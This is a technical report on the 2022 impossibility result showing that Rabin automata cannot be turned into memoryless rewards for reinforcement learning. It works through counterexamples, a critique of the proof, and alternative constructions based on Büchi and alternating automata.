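# The 2022 impossibility result of Sven Schewe and coauthors on turning Rabin automata into rewards

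## From logical requirements to rewards, and the translation that failed

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Rabin automata are finite machines that check whether unending behaviour meets a logical requirement. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved that no general method can translate the success rule of a Rabin automaton directly into rewards, for the usual ways of adding rewards up, unless the method uses extra memory. The paper, by Ernst Moritz Hahn (University of Twente), Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi (University of Colorado Boulder), and Sven Schewe and Dominik Wojtczak (University of Liverpool), appeared in October 2022 at ATVA, a conference on automated verification.

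A learning algorithm maximizes a number, but designers of safety-critical systems start from requirements such as "always avoid b and eventually stay in g", which a run of the system either meets or violates. Engineers have mostly translated such requirements into rewards by hand. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call that work "often tedious and error-prone". Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, write that rewards chosen step by step often fail to capture the user's intended goal. The alternative is to write the requirement in a formal language and let a program derive the rewards from it.

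### A grid with four cells

The six authors had worked on such translations before. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), presented at the TACAS conference in April 2019, describes a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one cell. The other cell in that row is labelled g₀, the other cell in that column is labelled g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell is labelled b, for bad. In every cell the agent can choose `rest`, which keeps it where it is, or `go`, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p, where 0 < p < 1.

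A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability T(s, a)(s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent does not know these probabilities. A strategy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on everything that has happened so far and may involve chance, but a positional strategy uses only the current state and no randomness. For example, "choose `go` in the start cell and `rest` everywhere else" is positional.

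The requirement on the grid is that the agent never enters b and eventually settles for good in g₀ or for good in g₁. In linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "at all times" and F means "at some time", it reads

[(F G g₀) ∨ (F G g₁)] ∧ G ¬b.

The objective here is omega-regular, meaning that it is a yes-or-no requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. The automaton has two states, *safe* and *trap*. It starts in *safe*, reads the label of the current cell at each step, and moves to *trap* forever once it reads b. Running the grid and the automaton side by side gives the product, whose states are pairs such as (start cell, *safe*). An agent that learns on the product also sees the automaton's state, which serves as a small memory.

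The automaton's two states record whether the agent has touched b, but no finite part of a run can determine whether it has come to rest in g₀. That depends on the acceptance condition, the rule that defines which infinite runs count as success based only on what recurs forever. Inf(ρ) denotes the set of automaton states that a run ρ visits infinitely often (some papers, including the one with the grid, use transitions instead of states). Four acceptance conditions matter here.

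| Condition | Given by | A run succeeds if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | a set F | it visits F infinitely often | Inf(ρ) ∩ F ≠ ∅ |
| Parity | a number π(q), the priority, for each state q | the highest priority that recurs forever is odd | max π(q) over q in Inf(ρ) is odd |
| Rabin | pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of a bad and a good set | for at least one pair, it visits Bᵢ only finitely often and Gᵢ infinitely often | for some i: Inf(ρ) ∩ Bᵢ = ∅ and Inf(ρ) ∩ Gᵢ ≠ ∅ |
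| Streett | pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) | for every pair, it visits Bᵢ only finitely often or Gᵢ infinitely often | for all i: Inf(ρ) ∩ Bᵢ = ∅ or Inf(ρ) ∩ Gᵢ ≠ ∅ |

The complement of a Rabin condition is a Streett condition with the good and bad sets swapped. A run fails the Rabin condition when, for every pair, it visits the bad set infinitely often or the good set only finitely often, which is what the Streett condition requires.

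The grid's automaton uses a Rabin condition with two pairs. In the pair (B₀, G₀), the good set G₀ contains the steps on which the automaton stays in *safe* and reads g₀. The bad set B₀ contains the steps on which it stays in *safe* and reads a cell with neither g₀ nor b. A run satisfies this pair exactly when it avoids b and eventually stays in the g₀ cell forever. The pair (B₁, G₁) is defined the same way for g₁. Steps into *trap* and inside it belong to none of the four sets, so a run that enters *trap* satisfies neither pair.

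A learning algorithm needs an aggregator, a rule that turns an infinite sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … into one number. The discounted sum is r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1, so early rewards weigh more than late ones. The long-run average is the limit of (r₀ + … + r₍N−1₎)/N as N grows, or the lower limit if the averages do not converge. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 10 at λ = 0.9 and a long-run average of 1. If it instead earns nothing for the first ten steps and 1 at every step after that, the discounted sum falls to about 3.5, but the average is still 1.

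### Why Rabin automata looked suitable

For both aggregators, every finite MDP has an optimal positional strategy. In the 2022 paper, Hahn and colleagues conclude that a reward on the product can be faithful to the requirement only if the best way to meet the requirement there needs no additional memory. Streett automata can fail this necessary condition, but deterministic Rabin automata satisfy it because the product always has a positional strategy that achieves the highest possible probability of success.

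As Le and colleagues recall, deterministic Rabin automata recognize exactly the omega-regular languages. Deterministic Büchi automata recognize only some of these languages. Nondeterministic Büchi automata recognize them all, but an agent may have to know the future to resolve their choices well. Deterministic parity automata also recognize them all, but converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton can multiply the number of states by a factorial factor. Researchers had long used deterministic Rabin automata to verify MDPs with a known model, and the first attempt to learn omega-regular objectives without such a model used them too.

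### Rewards from a single Rabin pair

That attempt came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, read the rewards straight off the acceptance condition. Their method forms the product, picks one Rabin pair, pays the agent a positive reward in the good set of that pair, charges a penalty in its bad set, and gives 0 elsewhere. In the notation of Hahn and colleagues, who attach the rewards to steps instead of states, the reward for pair i is

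ρᵢ(e) = −R₋ if e is in Bᵢ, R₊ if e is in Gᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

An automaton with k pairs yields k reward functions. The method learns one strategy for each, then checks whether any strategy meets the requirement with probability 1 by examining the sets of states in which each can end up circulating.

Hahn and colleagues report the 2014 claim as follows. If some strategy satisfies the objective with probability 1, then there are a pair i, a discount factor λ\* below 1 and a ratio R\* such that, whenever λ ≥ λ\* and R₋/R₊ ≥ R\*, every strategy that maximizes the discounted reward for pair i also satisfies the objective with probability 1. The intuition is that a discount factor near 1 encourages the agent to keep returning to the good set, however late it gets there, while a heavy penalty deters it from repeatedly returning to the bad set.

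On the grid, the right strategy is plain. The agent chooses `go` once, lands in g₀ or g₁, and rests there forever. It never enters b, so it succeeds with probability 1 whatever p is. The rewards tell a different story:

| Cell | Where `go` leads | Reward from pair 0 | Reward from pair 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | g₀ with probability p, g₁ with 1 − p | −R₋ | −R₋ |
| g₀ | start with probability p, b with 1 − p | R₊ | −R₋ |
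| g₁ | start with probability 1 − p, b with p | −R₋ | R₊ |
| b, and every cell after it | the automaton stays in *trap* | 0 | 0 |

Under the rewards from pair 0, an agent that reaches g₀ stays there and earns R₊ at every step. An agent that reaches g₁ can satisfy the requirement by staying there, but it would receive the penalty R₋ at every step, so it does better to choose `go` again. With probability 1 − p it then returns to the start cell and can try again for g₀, and with probability p it falls into b, where the penalties stop.

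Let V be the probability that this agent eventually reaches g₀ when it begins in the start cell, and W the same probability when it begins in g₁. From the start cell it reaches g₀ directly with probability p and otherwise lands in g₁. From g₁ it gets back to the start cell with probability 1 − p and otherwise loses for good. Hence

V = p + (1 − p)W and W = (1 − p)V.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V = p + (1 − p)²V, or V · (1 − (1 − p)²) = p. Since 1 − (1 − p)² equals p(2 − p), this gives V = 1/(2 − p). Exchanging p and 1 − p gives the success probability for pair 1, which is 1/(1 + p).

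At p = 1/2 both values are 2/3. The agent enters the forbidden cell in one run out of three, even though a strategy that never enters it was available from the first step. This is the worst case for the method, because for any other p one of the two pairs gives a value above 2/3, though neither reaches 1. The final check would show that both learned strategies fail, and there would be no third strategy to try.

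Tuning the discount factor or the penalty does not help. Under pair 0, staying in g₁ earns −R₋ at every step, the lowest reward anywhere in the product, so leaving is better than staying for any positive discount factor and any penalty size. A larger penalty only increases the incentive to leave a cell where the agent should stay.

The gap in the 2014 proof is in its first proposition, which Sadigh and colleagues state without proof as an easy consequence of their definition of success. Under that definition, almost every run must satisfy some Rabin pair, and different runs may satisfy different ones, but the proposition requires a single pair that works for all the runs of a strategy. On the grid, chance determines whether the agent ends up in g₀ or in g₁, and so which pair its run satisfies, but the method requires a pair to be chosen before learning begins. The experiments in the 2014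 paper could not have revealed this problem because both used automata with a single pair. In one, an agent patrolled two regions of a five-by-five grid while avoiding a third, and the other involved controlling the signals at two road intersections.

The method can also fail with a single pair. Hahn and colleagues give a second example, with one pair whose bad set is empty, which makes the Rabin condition a Büchi condition. A safe first action guarantees success, but if every accepting step earns the same positive reward, then for p > 1/2 the strategy with the highest average reward takes a different first action and is not optimal for the requirement. This happens because average reward depends on how often accepting steps occur, while the requirement is only that they never stop occurring. Suppose each accepting step earns a reward of 1. An agent that is certain to make an accepting step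 every tenth move satisfies the requirement better than one with an even chance of making one at every move or never making any, but its average reward is lower, at 0.1 against 0.5.

Neither example shows that Rabin automata themselves were at fault. The second flaw lay in the choice of reward, and the same 2018 paper supplied a better one for a suitable class of Büchi automata. The first flaw might also have been fixable with a better reward than the Berkeley group's. On this particular grid, a reward of 1 in either of the cells g₀ and g₁, as long as the automaton is still in *safe*, would lead the agent to the right strategy. But if the two cells were adjacent and the agent could move freely between them, it would collect just as much reward by going back and forth forever, which violates the requirement. Some other way of assigning rewards to the automaton's steps might work on both grids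 and in every other environment. In 2022, Hahn and colleagues took up the open question of whether such an assignment exists or every reward of this kind fails in some environment.

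## Why no reward on a Rabin automaton works in general

Hahn and colleagues showed that for some deterministic Rabin automata, every way of assigning rewards to the automaton's steps fails in some environment. To prove this, they first had to define which assignments to consider.

A memoryless reward translation is a function f(q, a, q′, P) that gives the reward when the automaton reads label a and moves from state q to state q′. P is a list of adjustable parameters, such as the size of a penalty. The designer chooses f knowing only the automaton. The parameters may differ between MDPs, but within one MDP the same step of the automaton always earns the same reward (or a random reward from the same distribution), whatever happened earlier. The 2014 rewards for a single Rabin pair have this form.

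### When a translation succeeds

Definition 8 of the 2022 paper is meant to say when such a function is correct. Let p(σ) be the probability that strategy σ meets the requirement, and v(σ) its expected aggregate reward. As printed, the definition demands that for every MDP and any two strategies σ₁ and σ₂,

p(σ₁) < p(σ₂) if and only if, for every ε > 0, some parameter values give v(σ₁) < v(σ₂) + ε.

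No reward function with finite values can satisfy this definition. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the same strategy σ, the left side becomes p(σ) < p(σ), which is false, and the right side becomes v(σ) < v(σ) + ε, which is true. Read literally, the definition would make the impossibility theorem trivially true, because no translations would exist, and the paper's list of five working translations would be wrong. Deleting ε does not repair the definition, because two strategies can both succeed with certainty and still earn different rewards.

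The intended condition is almost certainly that, for every MDP, some parameter values make every strategy that maximizes the expected reward also maximize the probability of success. Hahn, Perez and colleagues called this requirement faithfulness in *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata*, a paper at the same conference. Their theorem about Büchi automata has the same form, with a parameter that must exceed a threshold that depends on the MDP.

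Le and colleagues use a similar notion, the optimality-preserving translation, in which the rewards may depend on the environment's states and actions, but no part of them may depend on its transition probabilities. In the 2022 paper, the rewards may depend only on the automaton, while the parameters may depend on everything in the MDP, including the probabilities. An impossibility result under the 2022 definition therefore also applies to a designer who knows the environment perfectly but can use that knowledge only to set the parameters.

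### Two loops that share a state

The theorem is about eventual sets. A set of automaton states is eventual if a run on some infinite word visits exactly those states infinitely often. The acceptance condition determines whether each eventual set is accepting or rejecting.

The paper's main example is a Rabin automaton with three states, q₀, q₁ and q₂, which rejects a run exactly when it visits both q₁ and q₂ infinitely often. The following transitions fit that description. From q₀ the automaton moves to q₁ if it reads p and to q₂ otherwise, and from either state it returns to q₀ on any input. Two Rabin pairs express the condition, one with bad set {q₁} and good set {q₂}, and the other with the two sets swapped. The automaton accepts a run that eventually stays in the loop between q₀ and q₁ (loop one) or the loop between q₀ and q₂ (loop two), and rejects a run that keeps switching between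 the loops forever.

This automaton has three eventual sets. The sets {q₀, q₁} and {q₀, q₂} are accepting, but their union {q₀, q₁, q₂} is rejecting. A collection of accepting eventual sets is closed under union if every union of its members that is itself an eventual set is also accepting, and the same definition applies to rejecting sets. The accepting sets here are therefore not closed under union. The definition allows unions of more than two sets because three sets can form a ring, where a run can keep cycling through all three but not through just two.

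The rejecting sets of a Rabin automaton are always closed under union, so only the accepting sets can fail to be. For a given Rabin pair, each rejecting set either contains a bad state or contains no good state. If any of the sets contains a bad state, so does their union. Otherwise, none of them contains a good state, and neither does the union.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem also assumes that the aggregator is convex. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state but may use chance, and two such strategies can be mixed by tossing a coin at every step to decide which to follow. Hahn and colleagues call an aggregator convex if, in every MDP, any such mixture of optimal stationary strategies is also optimal. The discounted sum is convex because an optimal positional strategy picks, in every state, an action with the highest achievable discounted value, so a coin toss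 between two such actions achieves the same value.

By Theorem 3, if a deterministic automaton has a memoryless reward translation to a convex aggregator, then its accepting eventual sets and its rejecting eventual sets are both closed under union.

1. Take accepting eventual sets E₁, …, Eₙ whose union is also an eventual set. Build a test MDP with one state for each possible label, in which the agent can move from any state to any other with certainty. The agent can then spell out any word it likes, after a suitable first label.
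2. For each Eᵢ there is a stationary strategy ξᵢ on the product that steers the automaton into Eᵢ and keeps it there. It meets the requirement with probability 1.
3. Because the translation is correct, each ξᵢ earns a reward within ε of the maximum.
4. Because the aggregator is convex, a mixture of all the ξᵢ also earns close to the maximum, and so it too meets the requirement with the highest possible probability, which is 1.
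5. The mixture can be chosen so that it visits every state in the union infinitely often. Since it succeeds, the union must be accepting.

The argument for rejecting sets is the same, with minima in place of maxima. Corollary 1 applies the theorem to the three-state automaton, whose accepting sets are not closed under union, and concludes that it has no memoryless translation to a convex aggregator. The statement would be false without convexity, because an aggregator could take the automaton's states as its "rewards" and return 1 if the run is accepting and 0 otherwise. That would be faithful, but it only restates the original problem, and standard learning algorithms do not maximize such an aggregator.

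Hahn and colleagues give a second explanation by reversing the sign of every reward. If rewards for a Rabin condition worked, an agent could learn to violate the condition by maximizing the negated rewards, and a positional strategy would be enough. But violating a Rabin condition means satisfying a Streett condition, which may require memory. In the three-state example, the agent would have to visit both q₁ and q₂ infinitely often. In the test MDP, a positional strategy that always chooses in the same state can end up repeating only one of the loops. More generally, one can build an environment in which the agent makes its only choice at q₀, where it must either remember its last choice or toss a coin.

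Lemma 1 connects this explanation to the theorem. If an agent can produce accepting runs, but not with any positional strategy, it must keep varying its choice at some state. Fixing any one choice there confines the run to a smaller, rejecting set of states, and the union of these smaller sets is the original accepting set. So the rejecting sets are not closed under union. Applying the lemma to the complement shows that if violating a condition requires memory, the accepting sets of the original automaton are not closed under union.

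The sign-reversal argument, however, relies on more than faithfulness. A faithful reward guarantees that the strategies with the highest reward are the most successful, but it guarantees nothing about those with the lowest. The argument is a helpful intuition, but a direct calculation on the three-state automaton is more rigorous.

### An environment that defeats every choice of rewards

The calculation below does not come from the paper. It uses the intended, weaker reading of Definition 8 and involves no mixing of strategies.

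Loop one earns an average of x per step, and loop two earns an average of y. The environment always shows the same label on the way back to q₀, so each loop consists of the same two steps every time. A third pattern alternates between the loops forever. It repeats every four steps, two from each loop, so its average is (x + y)/2. It violates the requirement, yet it never earns less than the worse of the two loops. If x = 1 and y = 0.8, it earns 0.9.

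Now suppose the environment sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2. In each room the agent makes one choice, and the environment then forces it to continue in the same way forever.

| Room | Choice that succeeds | Choice that fails | The reward favours success only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loop one, earning x | alternation, earning (x + y)/2 | x > y |
| 2 | loop two, earning y | alternation, earning (x + y)/2 | y > x |

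An agent that picks the loop in both rooms succeeds with probability 1. No rewards can make this the only optimal behaviour, because x cannot be both larger and smaller than y. If x is larger, the agent chooses alternation in room 2 and succeeds only half the time. If x and y are equal, every choice earns the same, and the agent may fail in both rooms.

Adjusting the parameters does not help, because any change to x and y applies to both rooms. This is why the two rooms have to belong to one MDP. If each room were in a separate MDP, a designer could set x above y for room 1 and y above x for room 2.

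The same happens with discounting. Let X and Y be the discounted values of following loop one or loop two forever from q₀, and let μ = λ² be the discount over one lap. Alternation that begins with loop one is worth

X/(1 + μ) + μY/(1 + μ).

The weights 1/(1 + μ) and μ/(1 + μ) are positive and add up to 1, so the value lies between X and Y. If alternation begins with loop two, the weights swap. At λ = 0.9, with a reward of 1 on every step of loop one and 0.8 on every step of loop two, loop one is worth 10 and loop two is worth 8. Alternation is worth about 9.1 if it begins with loop one and about 8.9 if it begins with loop two, so the agent again prefers alternation in room 2.

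Some translations use a discount factor that varies from step to step. If the discounts over one lap are μ₁ and μ₂, the weights become (1 − μ₁)/(1 − μ₁μ₂) and μ₁(1 − μ₂)/(1 − μ₁μ₂), which also add up to 1. The paper's list of aggregators also includes the lower and upper limits of the reward sequence. Under these, the value of alternating is the smaller or the larger of the two loops' values, respectively, so alternating is never worse than both loops.

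### Testing the general proof

The three-state example therefore does not depend on the general proof, which is less secure. The three objections below are original to this report, and readers can check each by hand.

Step 3 of the proof shows at most that the strategies ξᵢ are nearly optimal, and even that requires more than faithfulness, which does not require every successful strategy to earn a high reward. Step 4 then applies convexity, which the paper defines only for exactly optimal strategies. A mixture of nearly optimal strategies can be far from optimal. For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is and 0 whenever it switches. With λ = 0.99, an agent that starts in A and stays there earns 100 in total, which is optimal, and one that moves to B and then stays there earns 99. A strategy that tosses a fair coin between these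 two plans at every step switches states half the time, so it earns only 50 on average.

**(b) Average reward.** Hahn and colleagues list the long-run average among the convex aggregators, but the same two states show that it is not convex under their definition. "Settle in A" and "settle in B" both have an average of 1 from either starting state, so both are exactly optimal, but their even mixture has an average of 1/2. Theorem 3 as stated therefore does not cover average reward, although the paper's conclusion includes it among the aggregators for which translation is impossible. The two-room environment shows that translation to average reward is impossible for the three-state automaton.

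**(c) States and transitions.** The theorem is stated in terms of states, but the rewards in Definition 8 can depend on transitions. This matters for another automaton in the paper, whose two states record whether the last letter was a or b. It accepts a run that eventually reads only a or only b. Its accepting eventual sets are {q₀} and {q₁}, and its only rejecting one is {q₀, q₁}. The accepting sets are not closed under union, so Theorem 3 would rule out a translation to any convex aggregator.

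Yet one exists. Suppose the learning episode ends with a small probability ε at every change of state, and the agent maximizes the probability that the episode never ends. If the state keeps changing forever, the episode ends with certainty. If it changes only finitely often, the probability that the episode never ends approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The product has only finitely many positional strategies, so for small enough ε, any of them that maximizes this probability also maximizes the chance of meeting the requirement. This aggregator is convex too, because mixing actions that each preserve the maximum probability also preserves it. The proof breaks down at the point described in (a). Settling in q₀ after starting in q₁ takes one change of state and is nearly optimal, but a mixture of settling in q₀ and settling in q₁ changes state forever.

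Considering transitions instead of states removes the conflict. Staying in q₀ and staying in q₁ use separate transitions, and a run that combines them must also use the transitions between the two states, which can be marked as rejecting. According to the union test in *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* (2023), an automaton can carry a parity condition on its existing transitions exactly when the union of two accepting cycles that share a state is always accepting and the union of two rejecting cycles that share a state is always rejecting. *Optimal Transformations of Muller Conditions* (2020) had already stated the test in terms of loops. The two-state automaton passes because its two accepting cycles share no state. The three-state automaton fails because both of its loops pass through q₀ and alternating between them uses no new transitions.

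Work on games supports the same distinction. Berthon and Le Roux (2026), in *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices*, studied two-player games on graphs whose positions have colours from a finite set and whose objectives do not depend on any finite beginning of a play. They proved that positional strategies suffice for both players in all such games exactly when the objective is a parity condition on ordered pairs of consecutive colours. Their running example is the objective "eventually alternate between a and b", which is a parity condition on pairs but not on single colours. The two-state automaton reverses this example, since repeating a state is good and changing it is bad.

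### How far the result reaches

The two-room construction works for any deterministic automaton with two accepting cycles that share a state and have a rejecting union. If the cycles have lengths m and n, alternating between them gives an average reward of (mx + ny)/(m + n), which again lies between x and y. This is a sound replacement for the part of Theorem 3 that matters for Rabin automata, at least for average and discounted rewards.

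A small amount of extra memory can be enough to avoid the impossibility. Hahn and colleagues note that, with acceptance defined on transitions, a Rabin automaton with a single state can recognize the language of the two-state example. Its transitions for a and b are two loops at the same state, so the impossibility applies. Adding one state that records the last letter removes the problem. In the three-state automaton, splitting q₀ into two copies, one for runs arriving from q₁ and one for runs arriving from q₂, has the same effect. Each switch between the loops then has its own transition, which the rewards can penalize.

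Many Rabin automata need no extra memory. If an automaton has only one pair, any two accepting cycles avoid its bad set and touch its good set, so their union does too. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) translates this case to discounted rewards, even against an opponent. The abstract of the 2022 paper describes any attempt to use Rabin automata directly, without extra memory, as "bound to fail". This is true of a method meant to handle every Rabin automaton in every environment, but a particular automaton may still have a faithful reward, and even the three-state automaton has one in some environments.

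## What the authors' own program can still do

The impossibility result does not affect most of the authors' program, because it concerns the form of the automaton and not the objective. Hahn and colleagues show the limits of the result in a table of eight acceptance conditions: Büchi, parity, Rabin, Streett and four relatives of the Büchi condition. A run satisfies a co-Büchi condition if it visits a given set F only finitely often. A generalized Büchi condition requires a run to visit each of several sets infinitely often, while a generalized co-Büchi condition requires it to visit at least one of several sets only finitely often. A weak automaton is a Büchi automaton in which any two states that can reach each other are either both in F or both outside it.

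| Condition | A positional strategy is enough to succeed | A positional strategy is enough to fail | Memoryless translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | yes | yes | yes |
| Büchi | yes | yes | yes |
| Co-Büchi | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalized Büchi | no | yes | no |
| Streett | no | yes | no |
| Generalized co-Büchi | yes | no | no |
| Rabin | yes | no | no |

A "no" in the last column means that some automata of that kind have no memoryless translation to a convex aggregator, though others may have one. An agent may need memory to satisfy a Streett or generalized Büchi condition, whereas with a Rabin or generalized co-Büchi condition it may need memory only to violate it. The three-state automaton is both Rabin and generalized co-Büchi, since it accepts a run that visits at least one of q₁ and q₂ only finitely often. The two-room environment therefore confirms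 the Rabin and generalized co-Büchi entries for average and discounted rewards, without the general proof.

The positive entries rely on five known translations, four from Büchi automata and one from parity automata, which also covers weak and co-Büchi conditions because they are special cases of parity. One way to translate parity is to end the episode with a small probability at every step, make that probability much larger for higher priorities, and give a reward of 1 if the episode ends at an odd priority. Once a run keeps cycling through the same states, the episode almost always ends at the highest recurring priority.

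Generalized Büchi conditions need only an added counter that records which set the agent must visit next. The counter turns the condition into a plain Büchi condition, but it requires one copy of the automaton for each set. In general, a learning method that gives rewards for several sets at once needs a record like this in the agent's state.

### Moving the objective to a Büchi automaton

Every omega-regular objective has a Büchi automaton suitable for learning, but it may have to be nondeterministic, in which case the agent chooses among the automaton's possible moves as well as its own actions. Suppose an automaton accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but must guess each letter before it appears and rejects after a wrong guess. If a fair coin picks the letters, the agent has no chance of guessing right forever, even though every sequence meets the objective. Hahn, Perez and colleagues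 (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, defined the class of automata that avoid this problem. An automaton is good-for-MDPs if, in every MDP, the best chance of an accepting run on the product equals the best chance of meeting the objective.

A deterministic Rabin automaton is easy to convert. In *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) make one extra copy of the automaton for each Rabin pair. The run starts in the original copy, which has no accepting states. At any step, the agent may jump to copy i, betting that the run will satisfy pair i. In that copy, the pair's good states are accepting, and visiting a bad state sends the run to a trap. If the original automaton has n states and k pairs, the new one has n(k + 1) + 1 states.

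For the three-state automaton, this gives ten states. In room 1 of the two-room environment, the agent jumps to the copy that forbids q₂ and follows loop one. In room 2, it jumps to the copy that forbids q₁ and follows loop two. The two loops now use different steps of the automaton, so a designer can reward both. An agent that alternates between the loops either stays in the original copy, where it gets no reward, or soon reaches the trap. The record of which copy the agent is in provides the extra memory that the theorem requires.

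### A coin toss at every accepting step

Hahn and colleagues defined rewards for such a Büchi automaton in a 2018 paper. They add a final state t to the product and choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching t and no other rewards. The learner does not need to know the transition probabilities, because a program can track the automaton and use a random draw at each accepting transition to decide whether to end the episode with a reward.

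To see why this works, consider a positional strategy that succeeds with probability a and reaches t with probability p(ζ). With probability 1, a run on the original product eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. If the set contains an accepting transition, the run succeeds, and the repeated coin tosses send it to t with probability 1. If the set contains none, the run fails, and it can reach t only through accepting transitions it took before entering the set. Hence p(ζ) is at least a.

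The excess is small when ζ is close to 1. A run that takes k accepting transitions on the way to a failing set reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). If f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters its final set, then

a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

As ζ approaches 1, p(ζ) therefore approaches a. Let δ be the gap in success probability between the best positional strategies and the best of the others, and let F be the largest value of f for any positional strategy and starting state. If (1 − ζ)F < δ, a strategy that is not optimal for the requirement reaches t with probability below a + δ, and the best strategy reaches t with probability at least a + δ. Every positional strategy that maximizes the reward is then optimal for the requirement. For example, with δ = 0.05 and F = 20, any ζ above 0.9975 satisfies the condition.

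Simply rewarding accepting transitions lacks this property. In the paper's second counterexample, "riskReward", a risky strategy can earn a higher average reward than a safe one. With the coin toss, the safe strategy is better because it reaches t with probability 1 and the risky one does not.

The safe value of ζ depends on δ and F, which both depend on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. No single value works for every MDP. Suppose one action leads through 69 accepting transitions to certain failure, and another succeeds with probability 1/2 and gives no accepting transitions when it fails. At ζ = 0.99, the first action reaches t with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, just over 1/2, so the agent chooses the action that always fails. A longer chain has the same effect for any larger ζ. The translation still counts as memoryless because the definition lets the parameters depend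 on the MDP.

If some strategy succeeds with probability 1, every ζ is correct in theory, since only a strategy that always succeeds can be certain to reach t. Hahn and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice with the experiment "deferred", whose model has 41 states and a single decision. Action a leads along a chain of accepting transitions into a region where success is impossible, and action b leads along a chain with no accepting transitions into a region where success is certain. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 20,000 episodes of length 80, and averaged five runs for each value of ζ.

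At low values of ζ, the algorithm rated the two actions as equally good. A chain of 20 accepting transitions, for instance, reaches t with a probability within one millionth of 1 at ζ = 0.5. The authors' software, Mungojerrie, chooses at random among actions that look equally good, so its strategy succeeded half the time. As ζ rose, the estimate for action a fell, and at some point the success rate jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for a reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. A model checker with full access to each MDP confirmed the success probabilities that the algorithm found on 21 models, which had 3 to 122 states and included the four-cell grid and both test problems from the 2014 paper.

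A high ζ has its own drawback because it delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99, an agent makes on average 100 accepting transitions before it receives any reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, instead give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and still end the episode there with probability 1 − ζ. The expected total is p(ζ)/(1 − ζ), so the ranking of strategies does not change. Discounting only after accepting transitions has the same effect without ending episodes. Successive accepting transitions then earn 1, ζ, ζ² and so on, and the number of moves between them does not affect the total. At ζ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to make an accepting transition every tenth move has an expected total of 100, while an agent with a 50% chance of making one at every move and a 50% chance of never making one has an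 expected total of 50.

### The price of avoiding Rabin automata

Using a Büchi automaton requires only one copy per Rabin pair, which avoids the factorial increase in states that a parity automaton can cause, but the agent must learn when and where to jump. Building a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton from an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

A designer also cannot use just any Büchi automaton that a general tool produces. Hahn and colleagues generated 1,000 random LTL formulas and translated them with a standard tool. Of the resulting automata, 315 were deterministic and therefore suitable. They proved that 115 of the other 685 were good-for-MDPs. Another 501 failed their test, which does not prove them unsuitable, and the test ran out of time on the remaining 69.

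The choice of automaton also affects how fast the agent learns. In the usual construction, the automaton makes one irreversible jump into a deterministic part, and the number of possible jumps can be exponential in the size of the original automaton. The same paper introduced "slim" automata, which never offer more than two choices. Two small, purpose-built tests show that the smallest automaton need not be the easiest to learn from. In the first, which had five requirements of the form "eventually always", the slim automaton had 275 states and the usual one had 7, but with the same learning settings the agent found the best strategy only with the slim one. In the second, the agent took chocolates from bowls, and the requirement was that a number eventually stay odd. The usual automaton, with three states, let the agent jump as soon as it saw an odd number. The slim one, with four, made it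 wait for two in a row, and only then did the agent learn reliably.

### Streett conditions and an imaginary opponent

The copying method for Rabin automata relies on a run needing to satisfy only one pair. A Streett condition requires a run to satisfy every pair, and a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for it may need a number of states exponential in the number of pairs. The same blowup can affect an agent that has to violate a Rabin condition, because that means satisfying a Streett condition.

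Hahn and colleagues use alternating automata, in which an opponent makes some of the choices, to avoid the exponential increase. The agent first declares that it has reached a region where it can satisfy every pair. From then on, whenever the run visits the bad set of a pair, the opponent may challenge the agent to visit the good set of that pair. The agent loses if it never makes this declaration or never answers the opponent's last challenge. The result is an ordinary Büchi game, which similar reward methods can handle. If the original automaton has n states and k pairs, the new one has n(k + 2) states.

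For example, an agent on the original product may have to remember which loop it took last to violate the three-state automaton's condition. In the game, the state includes the current challenge, so the agent only has to go where the opponent demands.

The real environment contains no opponent, so the finished controller needs the memory that was left out during learning. It records the order in which the run last visited the good sets, and follows the learned choice for a suitable challenge that has waited longest. With 100 states and 10 pairs, leaving this memory out lets the agent learn on an automaton with only 1,200 states, while the controller may have to distinguish up to 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders.

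### Requirements combined with other rewards

A yes-or-no requirement cannot express that one successful strategy is faster or uses fewer resources than another. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) adds a Büchi condition to a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards. The agent must first maximize its chance of satisfying the Büchi condition, and only then its discounted reward.

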